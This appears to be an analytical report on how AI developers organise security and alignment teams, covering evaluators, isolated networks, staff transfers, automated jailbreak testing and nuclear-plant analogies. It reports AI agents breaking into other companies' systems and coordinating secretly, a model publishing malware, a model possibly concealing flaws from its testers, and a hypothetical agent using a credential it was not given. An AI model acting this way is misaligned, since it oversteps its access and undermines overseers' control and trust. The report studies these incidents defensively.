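Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity and shared it with board members, and he said the human resources department gave him a warning for doing so. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, which summarises the interview, notes that he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

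Mowshowitz warned that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story, and OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure.

In both 2024 and 2026, OpenAI alleged a breach of confidentiality, and the accused described their conduct as normal consultation with outside experts. The public has not seen the disputed material in either case, so the similarity is weak evidence about who was right. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, whereas the 2026 letter defends close contact with outsiders. A researcher could consistently hold both views, wanting tighter protection for weights and freer discussion of safety problems.

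### Redacted reports

The simplest compromise is to write a full document for insiders and publish a redacted version. Anthropic shares its full Frontier Safety Roadmap with its staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public version leaves out valuable intellectual property and details of current protections that could help an attacker. This arrangement lets alignment researchers read the security team's plans, though it also exposes those plans to any disloyal employee.

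Redaction works less well when the hidden part is the evidence. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had led to them. The study includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see that the conclusions depend on hidden facts, but cannot judge whether they would draw the same conclusions. This is a serious loss because METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

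Anthropic said it made these redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A security team would recognise that concern, but it differs from keeping a password from a thief. Rivals will be interested in research methods for years, whereas a description of a security hole becomes much less dangerous once the company has fixed the hole. A company could therefore promise to publish some redacted material on a stated date.

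Another method is to combine information from several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public facts could appear in the joint public report. The public report describes the industry without identifying which developer has the weakest protections.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and use its systems. They can examine secrets without taking copies, which should reduce the conflict with security. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that evaluators could see material that it could not publish, and could share their conclusions. It required them to be independent, for example by holding no equity in the company.

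OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on 12 September, after complaints about the first review of the Hugging Face incident. In one letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the possibility that OpenAI had limited the review. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access or duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
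| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether monitors would notice | Six staff for four months | Restricted use of what employees tell it |
| METR | Misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Partly trained copies, transcripts and monitoring records | First phase covers one run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with raw chains of thought | No publication of results on internal-only models |
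| Goodfire | Debugging and monitoring training with interpretability | Analysis of models' internals | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praises the choice of evaluators and thinks their questions are worth asking. He considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work than to independent assessment.

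Some of the restrictions have a clear security purpose. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices on OpenAI's premises, so raw chains of thought do not have to pass through another organisation's network. OpenAI can also screen the staff Transluce sends, as it would screen its own.

The limits on conversation are harder to justify. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the discussion becomes substantive. Apollo can ask OpenAI to approve more people, but an employee who isn't on the list can't quietly report a problem. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. By contrast, Anthropic's agreement with METR on the summer's incidents lets employees share confidential information.

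These limits would matter a great deal in a review of how teams work together. Reviewers can use model transcripts to see what the agents did in June, but they would need to talk to staff and read their messages to learn why the on-call responders let the test continue. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* prioritizes alignment and safeguards, so the four agreements may leave that question unanswered even if they succeed.

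The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves another large gap, since an internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's agreement partly compensates by giving the board's Safety and Security Committee the full, unredacted findings and allowing Transluce to report publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Such disclosures let the public see where a review was incomplete without revealing the confidential information.

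*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the findings become public. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay suits alignment findings less well, because a company can repair a server in days but may need months of retraining to change a model's tendency, with no clear point at which the repair is complete. A fixed deadline for publication would prevent the delay from becoming indefinite.

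Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Anthropic's isolated research network

A more drastic approach is to move the most sensitive work onto an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems. An outside hacker would then have no direct route to the weights. Researchers inside could in principle have broad access to models, because copying anything out would be difficult.

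Security restrictions slow research. Suppose a researcher normally runs one experiment a day, and security staff need half a day to check the new code for each one before it enters the network. The researcher will complete about three experiments a week instead of five, unless staff can check the code while other experiments run. Alignment researchers could be slowed more than most, since they often use public software and work with people outside the company.

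Anthropic built a prototype partly to measure this cost. It had planned to finish the first phase by 15 May 2026, but moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Early discussions had also left Anthropic "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the prototype. It had recreated its main research workflows under extreme security practices and examined the systems that would take longest to change. It spent most of the effort running ordinary workloads in the test environments to see how much productivity researchers would lose. It did not build matching physical protections, and it published no figure for the lost productivity, so outsiders can't tell whether isolation would reduce researchers' output by 5% or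 by half.

Anthropic's next steps suggest that it considers partial isolation more practical. It plans to soon run inference (using a finished model to produce answers) in isolated environments. It has also listed the security controls that full isolation would need and begun to introduce them in its existing systems. Inference is probably easier to isolate than research because it mainly needs text to go in and out, while researchers constantly bring in new code and data.

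The October update leaves the doubts from May in place. Even a well-isolated research network would need some way to receive software, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant for that purpose.

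## Moving people and tools between the teams

Anthropic postponed its isolated-network prototype in May 2026 because it wanted the same staff for more urgent security work. Hiring takes months, so a developer that needs better security within weeks has to move people from other work. It can also borrow methods from its other safety teams and have its models do some of the work.

### Anthropic's hardening effort of April 2026

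In early April Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The reasons included Mythos, the growing use of agents, and the pace at which Anthropic was building new infrastructure, which a security operation of fixed capacity could not match.

About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from reinforcement learning or pretraining, the long first stage of training, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This rule is better than a fixed end date because teams can't leave before finishing the work, but Anthropic has not published the criteria.

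The company lists these results:

- Fewer people and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.
- Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default.
- Internal services must confirm each other's identity before they communicate.
- Engineers retired outdated configurations and some services that many systems shared.
- The isolated environments in which Anthropic runs its workloads have tighter restrictions.
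- Staff can see unexpected behaviour on more individual machines as it happens.

Most of these changes restrict a misaligned model as much as a human intruder. For example, blocking outgoing traffic and retiring shared services could have obstructed the route OpenAI's agents took through a shared server.

The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run in outside partners' environments. One of the four break-ins by Claude models had already happened in January, but nobody discovered it during the spring. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July, because the models were on a partner's system with an open connection. That is a fair defence of the work Anthropic did, but it also shows that the work was narrow.

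Anthropic does not explain the omission. One likely reason is that the test systems held little worth stealing. The effort may also have included few people whose usual job was to consider what a model might do, since Anthropic says that security staff directed it and that the researchers who joined came from pretraining and reinforcement learning.

In the same month, Anthropic also froze changes to its production training environments so that their owners could repair them. The repairs needed people who understood reinforcement learning. The freeze may have freed some researchers to help with security, or the security effort may have taken people away from the repairs. Anthropic has not said how it divided staff between the two.

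### OpenAI's transfers after the Hugging Face break-in

After its models broke into another company, OpenAI temporarily moved 25% of its production engineering team to security, according to a figure credited to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI confirmed in August that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but gave no headcount. Without the size of the team, readers can't tell whether 25% is more or fewer people than Anthropic's 150. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* adds that many teams paused other work to focus on prevention, detection and incident response.

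| | Anthropic, from April 2026 | OpenAI, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Exposure growing faster than defences | The break-in, and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
| People moved | About 150 product engineers, plus researchers | Reportedly 25% of production engineering |
| Where they went | Security, safeguards, reliability, privacy | Security, safety, alignment |
| Work delayed | Most new product features, some research | Reinforcement learning for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer |
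| Condition for resuming | Exit criteria for each team | New security requirements for each type of research work |

Only OpenAI says it moved people to alignment, although it doesn't say how many. In mid-August, many Astra training runs and tests were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Otherwise, the people studying why the agents had misbehaved might have had to wait behind those training the next model.

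Computing power moved as well. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Borrowed engineers eventually go back to their old jobs, but the monitoring needs this computing power for as long as it runs.

### Urgent help and lasting skill

A temporary transfer can get a lot done quickly. Suppose 150 engineers join a security team for ten weeks and each spends the first three weeks learning the work. They then do 1,050 weeks of productive work, about as much as 23 permanent specialists do in a year of 46 working weeks. But the 450 weeks of learning are largely wasted if everybody then leaves, and a second emergency a year later would require much of that training again. The estimate also leaves out the time experienced security staff spend supervising the newcomers.

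This makes transfers well suited to jobs with a clear end, such as closing unused accounts or replacing an old service. They are poorly suited to ongoing work, because a product engineer who has gone back to building features will not be there to check the network settings before every hacking test or notice when permissions build up again after a clean-up.

OpenAI's security problems may be too long-standing for staff on loan for a few months to fix. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who say that some staff raised concerns about security practices before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. These sources are anonymous, and the company is now much larger, but if the habits go back that far, permanent staff and managers will have to change them.

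On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a new security sprint, in which outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Cathedral is apparently the startup whose agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. OpenAI was still relying on short bursts of extra effort. Another push so soon after the summer's could mean that the first left gaps or that attackers' tools had improved.

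### The postponed "moonshot" projects

Emergency work can also displace other safety work, as Anthropic's most ambitious security projects show. In February the company promised to start one to three of these "moonshots" by 1 April. It chose two: the isolated research network and the system for checking which model produced an output.

On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic announced that it would delay the network project by four and a half months. The other project kept its September deadline. The postponed phase required only an inventory of the components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic could not spare the staff for even this work, which suggests that few people there had the right skills, or that those who did were very busy.

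The company argued that ordinary security improvements would do more for safety, and it was probably right in the short term. Thieves look for the weakest point, and plans for a future network do not protect the weights today. The case against the delay is that isolated systems take a long time to build, and an early inventory shows what to start on first. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The delay used up more than half the time between the original deadline and the start of 2027.

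Anthropic finished the postponed work by the new date. Some of the other candidates from February have no public deadline. They included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and software that learns how users and services normally behave and flags unusual behavior. Another was a trial in which everyone, including researchers, would use models through a controlled interface instead of handling the raw weights. That would make theft harder, but interpretability researchers would need an interface that let them examine a model's internal signals. Security and alignment staff would have had to design it together, and a trial might have shown whether they could.

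### Automated attacks on the misuse filters

The safeguards team has also adopted red-teaming, which alignment researchers borrowed from security. Anthropic runs bug bounties that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks, or ways to get a model to give harmful answers despite its filters. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that could match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it met the goal on 6 October.

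The comparison used bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September on the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic's automated system attacked the same eight questions on three generations of filters, which gave 24 comparisons. It beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is strong evidence that the system is good at finding jailbreaks, although the 24 results are not independent. If an attack that works on one generation of filters usually works on the next, there are effectively only eight comparisons. Even then, a system no better than the best human would win all eight by luck only about once in 256 tries. Even if the system matches the best submission, the participants together may have found a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic judged its own findings to be more substantial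 overall, but has not yet published the detailed account it promised.

The main benefit for the safeguards team is speed, because it can test a new filter within two days and repair it before release instead of waiting for outsiders to find the weaknesses. The result is less reassuring about the filters, since in every comparison the system found an attack at least as good as the best human one. Anthropic has not said how many of these attacks its filters now block, and a well-funded attacker could build a similar system. The test also cannot detect a filter that nobody has switched on, as happened in the 133 million exchanges with contractors.

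The result is almost no evidence about alignment. In a jailbreak test, the tester tries to extract a particular answer and can check whether they got it. Alignment researchers look for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, and they often cannot describe it beforehand. The filters are also separate from the model, so getting past them does not show how the model acts when nobody is attacking it. For example, Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test without anyone jailbreaking it.

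That difference may help explain why Anthropic finished this goal almost three months early but fell short on testing its alignment arguments. A search is easier to automate when a computer can recognise success, and alignment researchers rarely have such a clear target. They can create one by training a flaw into a model and checking whether their methods find it, but this works only for flaws they have thought of.

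### Models that test their developers' defences

Anthropic and OpenAI also use models to attack their own systems. Anthropic has had its models probe its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. OpenAI is building similar tools to regularly test its research environments, including the shared services that its agents exploited. Its existing security and red teams did the first assessments, and OpenAI wants the testing to become more autonomous and continuous.

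*The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes using models to search for routes an attacker could take through the company and to check code before release. Brockman also had a publicly available model examine his simple personal website, which had little to attack. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent the next hour fixing them. Brockman acknowledges that many were probably harmless on their own, and the post gives no comparable figures for OpenAI's systems.

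A long list of possible flaws can be a burden. Brockman calls producing more findings for people to check an "anti-goal" and wants models to help repair the flaws they find. Brockman recommends that other companies start cautiously, with a model that only reads past alerts and suggests verdicts while a person makes every decision. OpenAI has gone much further and already uses AI to sort nearly all of its initial alerts.

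A company that tests its security with its own models still needs outsiders to test it. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that three people from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They had found a way in that OpenAI's defenders had either missed or not yet closed.

Another difficulty is that a model testing its own sandbox may be misaligned. It could find five holes and report only four. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so its security will increasingly depend on whether those models are aligned. An alignment team's doubts about a model should therefore affect which security tasks the company gives it.

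Security staff could check the model by planting flaws that only a few people know about. If they hid 20 and the model reported 18, they could estimate that it finds about 90% of flaws of that kind. The estimate would be too high if the real flaws were harder to find, or if the model recognised the planted ones and reported those while concealing others. Alignment researchers could look for signs of concealment in its reasoning and internal signals. A model from another developer would provide a second opinion, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to such testing.

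OpenAI's security and alignment teams have also adopted methods from each other's fields. The company's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a technique related to interpretability research. The system pages security staff when it finds something serious. Alignment researchers are adopting the graded responses that security teams use for incidents. OpenAI's plan sets thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on severity, staff would contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next run.

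### Jobs that span both subjects

Tools are easier to share than judgement, which is a reason to employ some people who understand both security and alignment. OpenAI's head of Preparedness had such a job on paper, but the most recent head had left the post by August 2026. The company's research leader for cybersecurity, whom it mentioned to Engadget, now comes closest to a joint role, although that job concerns what models can do.

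At Anthropic, the AI control researchers who read flagged transcripts do both security and alignment work. Like security analysts, they assume the agent might be hostile, but they also need an alignment researcher's understanding of why a model might behave that way. Because they do this work permanently, they can use what they learn from one strange transcript when they read the next, which is much harder for an engineer on a ten-week transfer.

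People can also learn from each other without changing jobs. The Decoder describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference where Dalton, a security engineer, and a colleague, Wallace, jointly presented the Hugging Face incident. They warned that it amounted to fully autonomous hacking by AI, and that criminals would soon attempt the same thing on purpose. To prepare such a talk, two specialists have to agree on what happened. OpenAI could ask the people who respond to its next incident to agree on a joint account while the evidence is fresh and before they return to their own teams.

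## Merged, separate or linked teams: the arguments

Two specialists will find it easier to agree on an account of an incident if they already work together. A company can arrange this in at least four ways:

- Safety inside research: alignment researchers and evaluators report to the head of research, while the security team reports to someone else.
- One risk function: a single executive outside research, such as a chief risk officer, manages both security and alignment.
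- Written protocols: the teams stay separate, but written rules settle when they must share information and who may act.
- Embedded specialists: a few security engineers work inside the alignment team and a few alignment researchers inside the security team, while still answering to their home teams.

Companies can combine these. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation resembles safety inside research, for example, but its planned misalignment protocol relies on written rules.

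### Safety inside research

A model's behaviour is easiest to change before training starts. If an alignment researcher notices that a training task rewards cheating, a colleague may be able to fix it in an afternoon. By the time of a pre-release review, the company may have spent months training the model, and the reviewer can do little except ask for a delay. Many important choices also look too routine for a formal review, as Anthropic's choice of training environments for Mythos 5 did. Someone who works with the training staff every day has a chance to question them.

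The obvious drawback of this design is that it reduces independence. A head of research usually wants to finish the next model, and here also decides the pay and promotion of the people who might advise against it. Even if nobody orders them to keep quiet, those people may raise fewer objections after seeing which ones annoy their manager.

A company can reduce this problem by separating advice from the power to stop work. Day-to-day advice is better when it comes from people close to the research, and only a few decisions, such as whether to release a model or restart a halted run, need someone independent. The company could give those decisions to an executive outside research and let safety staff send objections straight to the board. This answers much of the concern about independence but does little for security, because the security team would still learn of a risky training environment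 only if someone in research thought to mention it.

### One risk function and the three lines of defence

The best reason to put security and alignment under one executive is that a manager who had to approve both teams' decisions would have a good chance of noticing when each team relies on a protection that the other has relaxed. For example, security staff might let agents use a sensitive computing cluster because alignment tests found no sign of sabotage, while alignment researchers accept fairly light testing because they believe security keeps agents away from sensitive clusters.

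Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could apply it.

| Line | Its job | Who would do it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build the product and manage its risks | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer |
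| Second | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it | Risk management, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team |
| Third | Check the other two independently and report to the board | Internal audit |

A single risk function would be an unusually large second line of defense. Schuett argues that explicitly assigning the roles of each line would expose gaps, including risks that two teams each assume the other is handling. Schuett also warns that dividing top responsibility for AI risk among several executives can dilute it.

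Alignment teams do not fit neatly into the three lines of defence model. They have the expertise to challenge researchers, but Schuett says companies should generally not give technical safety teams second-line duties, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. This advice may be out of date, since alignment researchers now supply much of the evidence in companies' risk reports. A harder problem is that security engineers and alignment researchers both build protections and criticise other people's plans. A department containing both teams would often be checking its own work, so it would need an internal auditor who understood both subjects. Schuett found few signs that the smaller AI companies had internal audit teams.

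The model has many critics. Schuett summarises a 2015 paper by Arndorfer and Minto, who found that first-line staff often had reasons to put profit before caution. The second line was often too close to those staff and lacked the skill to challenge them, and internal audit depended heavily on the ability of individual auditors. Other critics say that the extra layers are costly or that the model creates a false sense of security. As Davies and Zhivitskaya put it, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett accepts that these weaknesses are real but thinks companies can reduce them by applying the model well.

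For AI developers, the most worrying criticism is that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Alignment researchers who leave the research department no longer hear about strange training results in casual conversation. The company could give them direct access to training records and transcripts so that they don't depend on summaries. It could also keep a separate head for each field, so that security specialists don't set the standard for alignment research, or alignment researchers the standard for security. Even then, the researchers would hear about many training decisions only after they were made.

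### Written protocols and a locked door at a nuclear plant

Security and alignment need different training, and separate teams can each hire and promote by their own standards. Written protocols link the teams without a reorganisation, so each team keeps its depth of expertise. The protocols can also work quickly in an emergency, because the company has already decided whom to call.

Nuclear plants have long had to coordinate two similar groups, safety staff who try to prevent accidents and security staff who try to prevent theft and sabotage. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's International Nuclear Safety Group, explains that many measures serve both purposes, such as the reinforced building around a reactor, but that others help one and hinder the other. A barrier that slows attackers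 can also slow firefighters, and switching off the power for maintenance can disable surveillance cameras.

Locked doors are a simple example. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor and can boil dry in as little as five minutes. Operators had to run to pumps and valves in locked compartments. *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's investigation, records that one of them had a key card but no door keys, and worried on the way that the card would fail. The operators got through and brought the plant under control.

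The NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* describes how the cards failed at the Surry plant in Virginia. A pipe burst about 50 feet from a card reader, and the steam and water soaked it. Cards then stopped opening the plant's doors, and an operator was briefly stuck in a stairway. Staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there instead. The plant later installed electric override switches.

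A joint review could have caught this before anyone installed the reader. The security specialist would want the door to stay locked if the reader broke, and the operator would point out that an accident might break the reader just when staff needed to get through. An override that only authorised staff can use meets both needs. Under the NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, US plants must now assess the consequences for both safety and security before changing equipment, procedures or access restrictions. The NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) suggests using set screening questions and lists everyday changes to watch for, such as parking a trailer where it blocks the guards' view. Plants must also audit the arrangement at least every two years.

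An AI developer could use a similar check. Before security staff block a network connection, an alignment researcher could ask whether any training task needs it, because blocking it can make the task impossible and so encourage a model to cheat. Before alignment researchers start keeping every transcript, a security engineer could ask what passwords the transcripts contain.

A protocol's weakness is that it covers only what its writers foresaw. By 1983 an NRC committee had recognised that security measures could harm safety, but this did not prevent the failure at Surry. OpenAI's responders identified the agents' message board in June 2026, but the leaders handling the next incident did not know about it. A protocol is also less useful for problems that build up slowly, because no single event triggers it.

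Companies can write broader triggers, so that staff must report any crossed boundary even when they have a harmless explanation for it. They can also run joint exercises, as INSAG-24 recommends for nuclear plants. In one example, attackers enter a plant and try to cause an accident, so that guards and operators discover where they get in each other's way. INSAG-24 also recommends that a single management structure at each plant have final responsibility for both safety and security, with a single chain of command in an emergency. The plant keeps its specialist teams and written reviews, but one person at the top can settle a dispute.

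### Embedded specialists

Placing security and alignment staff in each other's teams lets them influence each other's work earlier than any other design does. A security engineer who sits with the alignment team can hear about a new test environment while it is still being planned and ask where its network connection goes. An alignment researcher in the security team can explain why an agent might look for passwords even when no one is controlling it.

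A lone specialist embedded in another team may gradually adopt that team's priorities or fall behind in their own field. Embedded staff also need access to both security logs and model transcripts, which makes their accounts more valuable to attackers. They are seldom on duty at night. Staffing one position around the clock takes five or six people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays, and few developers could spare that many alignment researchers for a security operations room.

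Companies can deal with the first problem by embedding people in pairs, rotating them every year or so and letting their home teams decide on promotions. They can limit the access problem by opening records only for a particular project or incident. An on-call rota makes more sense for night cover than permanent embedding.

Security and alignment teams could train each other's staff, which would take fewer resources. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two advisory groups, recommends this for nuclear specialists. It also calls for a shared glossary, because nuclear security and nuclear safety use some terms differently. One could help AI developers too, because a security analyst and an alignment researcher may disagree about what counts as a false positive.

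The advisory groups go further and suggest a joint culture of safety and security as a possible long-term goal. They think separate cultures were useful while nuclear security was still catching up with safety, but closer coordination may now work better. If AI developers followed the same path, they would first protect alignment, the younger field, from being absorbed by a larger team, then bring it closer to security once it was well established. The difficulty with waiting is that AI agents are already causing incidents that need both teams.

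### How much evidence there is

Nobody has shown that any of these designs leads to fewer serious incidents at AI developers. The companies have had few known incidents and have changed many things at once after each one, so it would be hard to say which change helped.

The three lines of defence model has a much longer record, but little evidence supports it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% said their organisations followed the model, yet Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the study was small and measured only perceptions. The model's popularity is also weak evidence that it works, because regulators began recommending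 it after the financial crisis of 2007–08 and companies may have adopted it to satisfy them.

Nuclear advice rests mostly on engineering judgement and individual cases. The NRC reports that its rules improved coordination between security and operations staff, which is encouraging but does not show how many accidents they prevented. Its estimate suggests that locked doors were a small part of the overall danger. The NRC assumed that card readers would fail in 1% of emergencies, that the override would be unavailable in 1% of those cases, and that operators would then fail to break through in time in 12% of cases in the worst type of accident it considered. Together, these give about a 1 in 83,000 chance that a failed reader would prevent an operator from acting in that type of accident.

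The NRC gave the issue a low priority, but by the same figures, the chance would be about one in 830 without the override. The calculation assumes the failures are independent, so it would understate the chance if the accident that soaked the reader also disabled the override.

Regulators have not settled on one structure either. The 2023 report lists Canada, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States as having one regulator for both nuclear safety and security, and Australia and France as having two. The report accepts either arrangement if the people responsible coordinate well. The IAEA was still collecting advice for regulators in *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024).

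The comparison with nuclear plants also has important limits. Nuclear specialists separate accidents from attacks by asking whether someone meant to cause harm, but investigators may be unable to establish intent when a model misbehaves. Unlike a faulty pump, an agent that gets stuck might try to get around its own access restrictions, so its developer has to treat it as both a possible fault and a possible intruder.

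A plant's layout can stay much the same for decades, while an AI developer may change its models and training environments every week. A full joint review of each change would be impractical, so the developer would have to reserve it for changes that affect what agents can reach, what monitors can see or which behavior training rewards in risky tasks.

Governments also tell nuclear operators what kind of attack they must be able to withstand, and regulators can refuse them a licence. AI developers still set much of their own standard. Nuclear plants can therefore rely on outside pressure to keep a joint review going when it becomes inconvenient, but an AI developer may have to keep it going without that pressure. Schuett thinks lessons from banks and other industries have similar limits, because AI companies focus more on research and their products create a wider range of risks.

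### An agent uses a credential it was not given

Suppose an agent is repairing a data-processing job at nine one evening. Its credential does not open a folder it needs, so it uses a key that an engineer left in a script, copies the files and finishes the repair. It moves on to the next job in the same run. The engineer is on holiday, so security software flags the login at once. A transcript monitor flags the agent's reasoning an hour later. The table assumes the company uses each design on its own.

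| Design | Who hears first | Who can stop the run | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inside research | A security analyst | The head of research or a deputy; security can only cancel the key | Alignment and training staff learn about the model, security about the key |
| One risk function | A duty officer who receives both alerts | The duty officer, if the function has authority over research | Security and alignment together; training staff get a report |
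| Written protocols | A security analyst, who must page an alignment researcher if an agent is involved | Either of them | Both teams, if the protocol requires a joint review |
| Embedded specialists | A security analyst, with an alignment researcher nearby only in office hours | Whoever could stop it before | Both teams, through the specialists they host |

If the safety team were part of research, the analyst would probably suspect that someone had stolen the key, cancel it and try to reach the engineer, but the agent would keep running. At ten, an alignment researcher would see the transcript, recognise that the model was taking a shortcut, and could ask the head of research to stop the run. The head of research might hesitate if the run was due to finish by morning. The training staff could start on a fix the next day, but they might not hear that hundreds of other agents had also been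 able to see the key.

The duty officer of a single risk function would have both the security and the alignment findings by ten. But if the function could only advise, the officer would still have to wake the head of research. The training staff would later receive a report from another department, and might be slower to act on it than on a problem they had found themselves.

Under a written protocol, the outcome could depend on whether the software can show that an agent made a login. Suppose the rule says that staff must page an alignment researcher whenever an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it. The log shows the engineer's name, because the agent used the engineer's key. Unless the software also identifies the agent, the analyst won't know that the rule applies until the transcript alert arrives. If the software does identify it, the analyst and the researcher can both be looking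 at the case within minutes, and either can pause the run before they agree on why the agent took the key.

Embedding a member of each team in the other would help little at nine in the evening, and it would give nobody new authority to stop the run. It would help more the next morning, when the security engineer in the alignment team could search other training environments for exposed keys. The alignment researcher in the security team could help design training tasks that reward an agent for asking for access it lacks.
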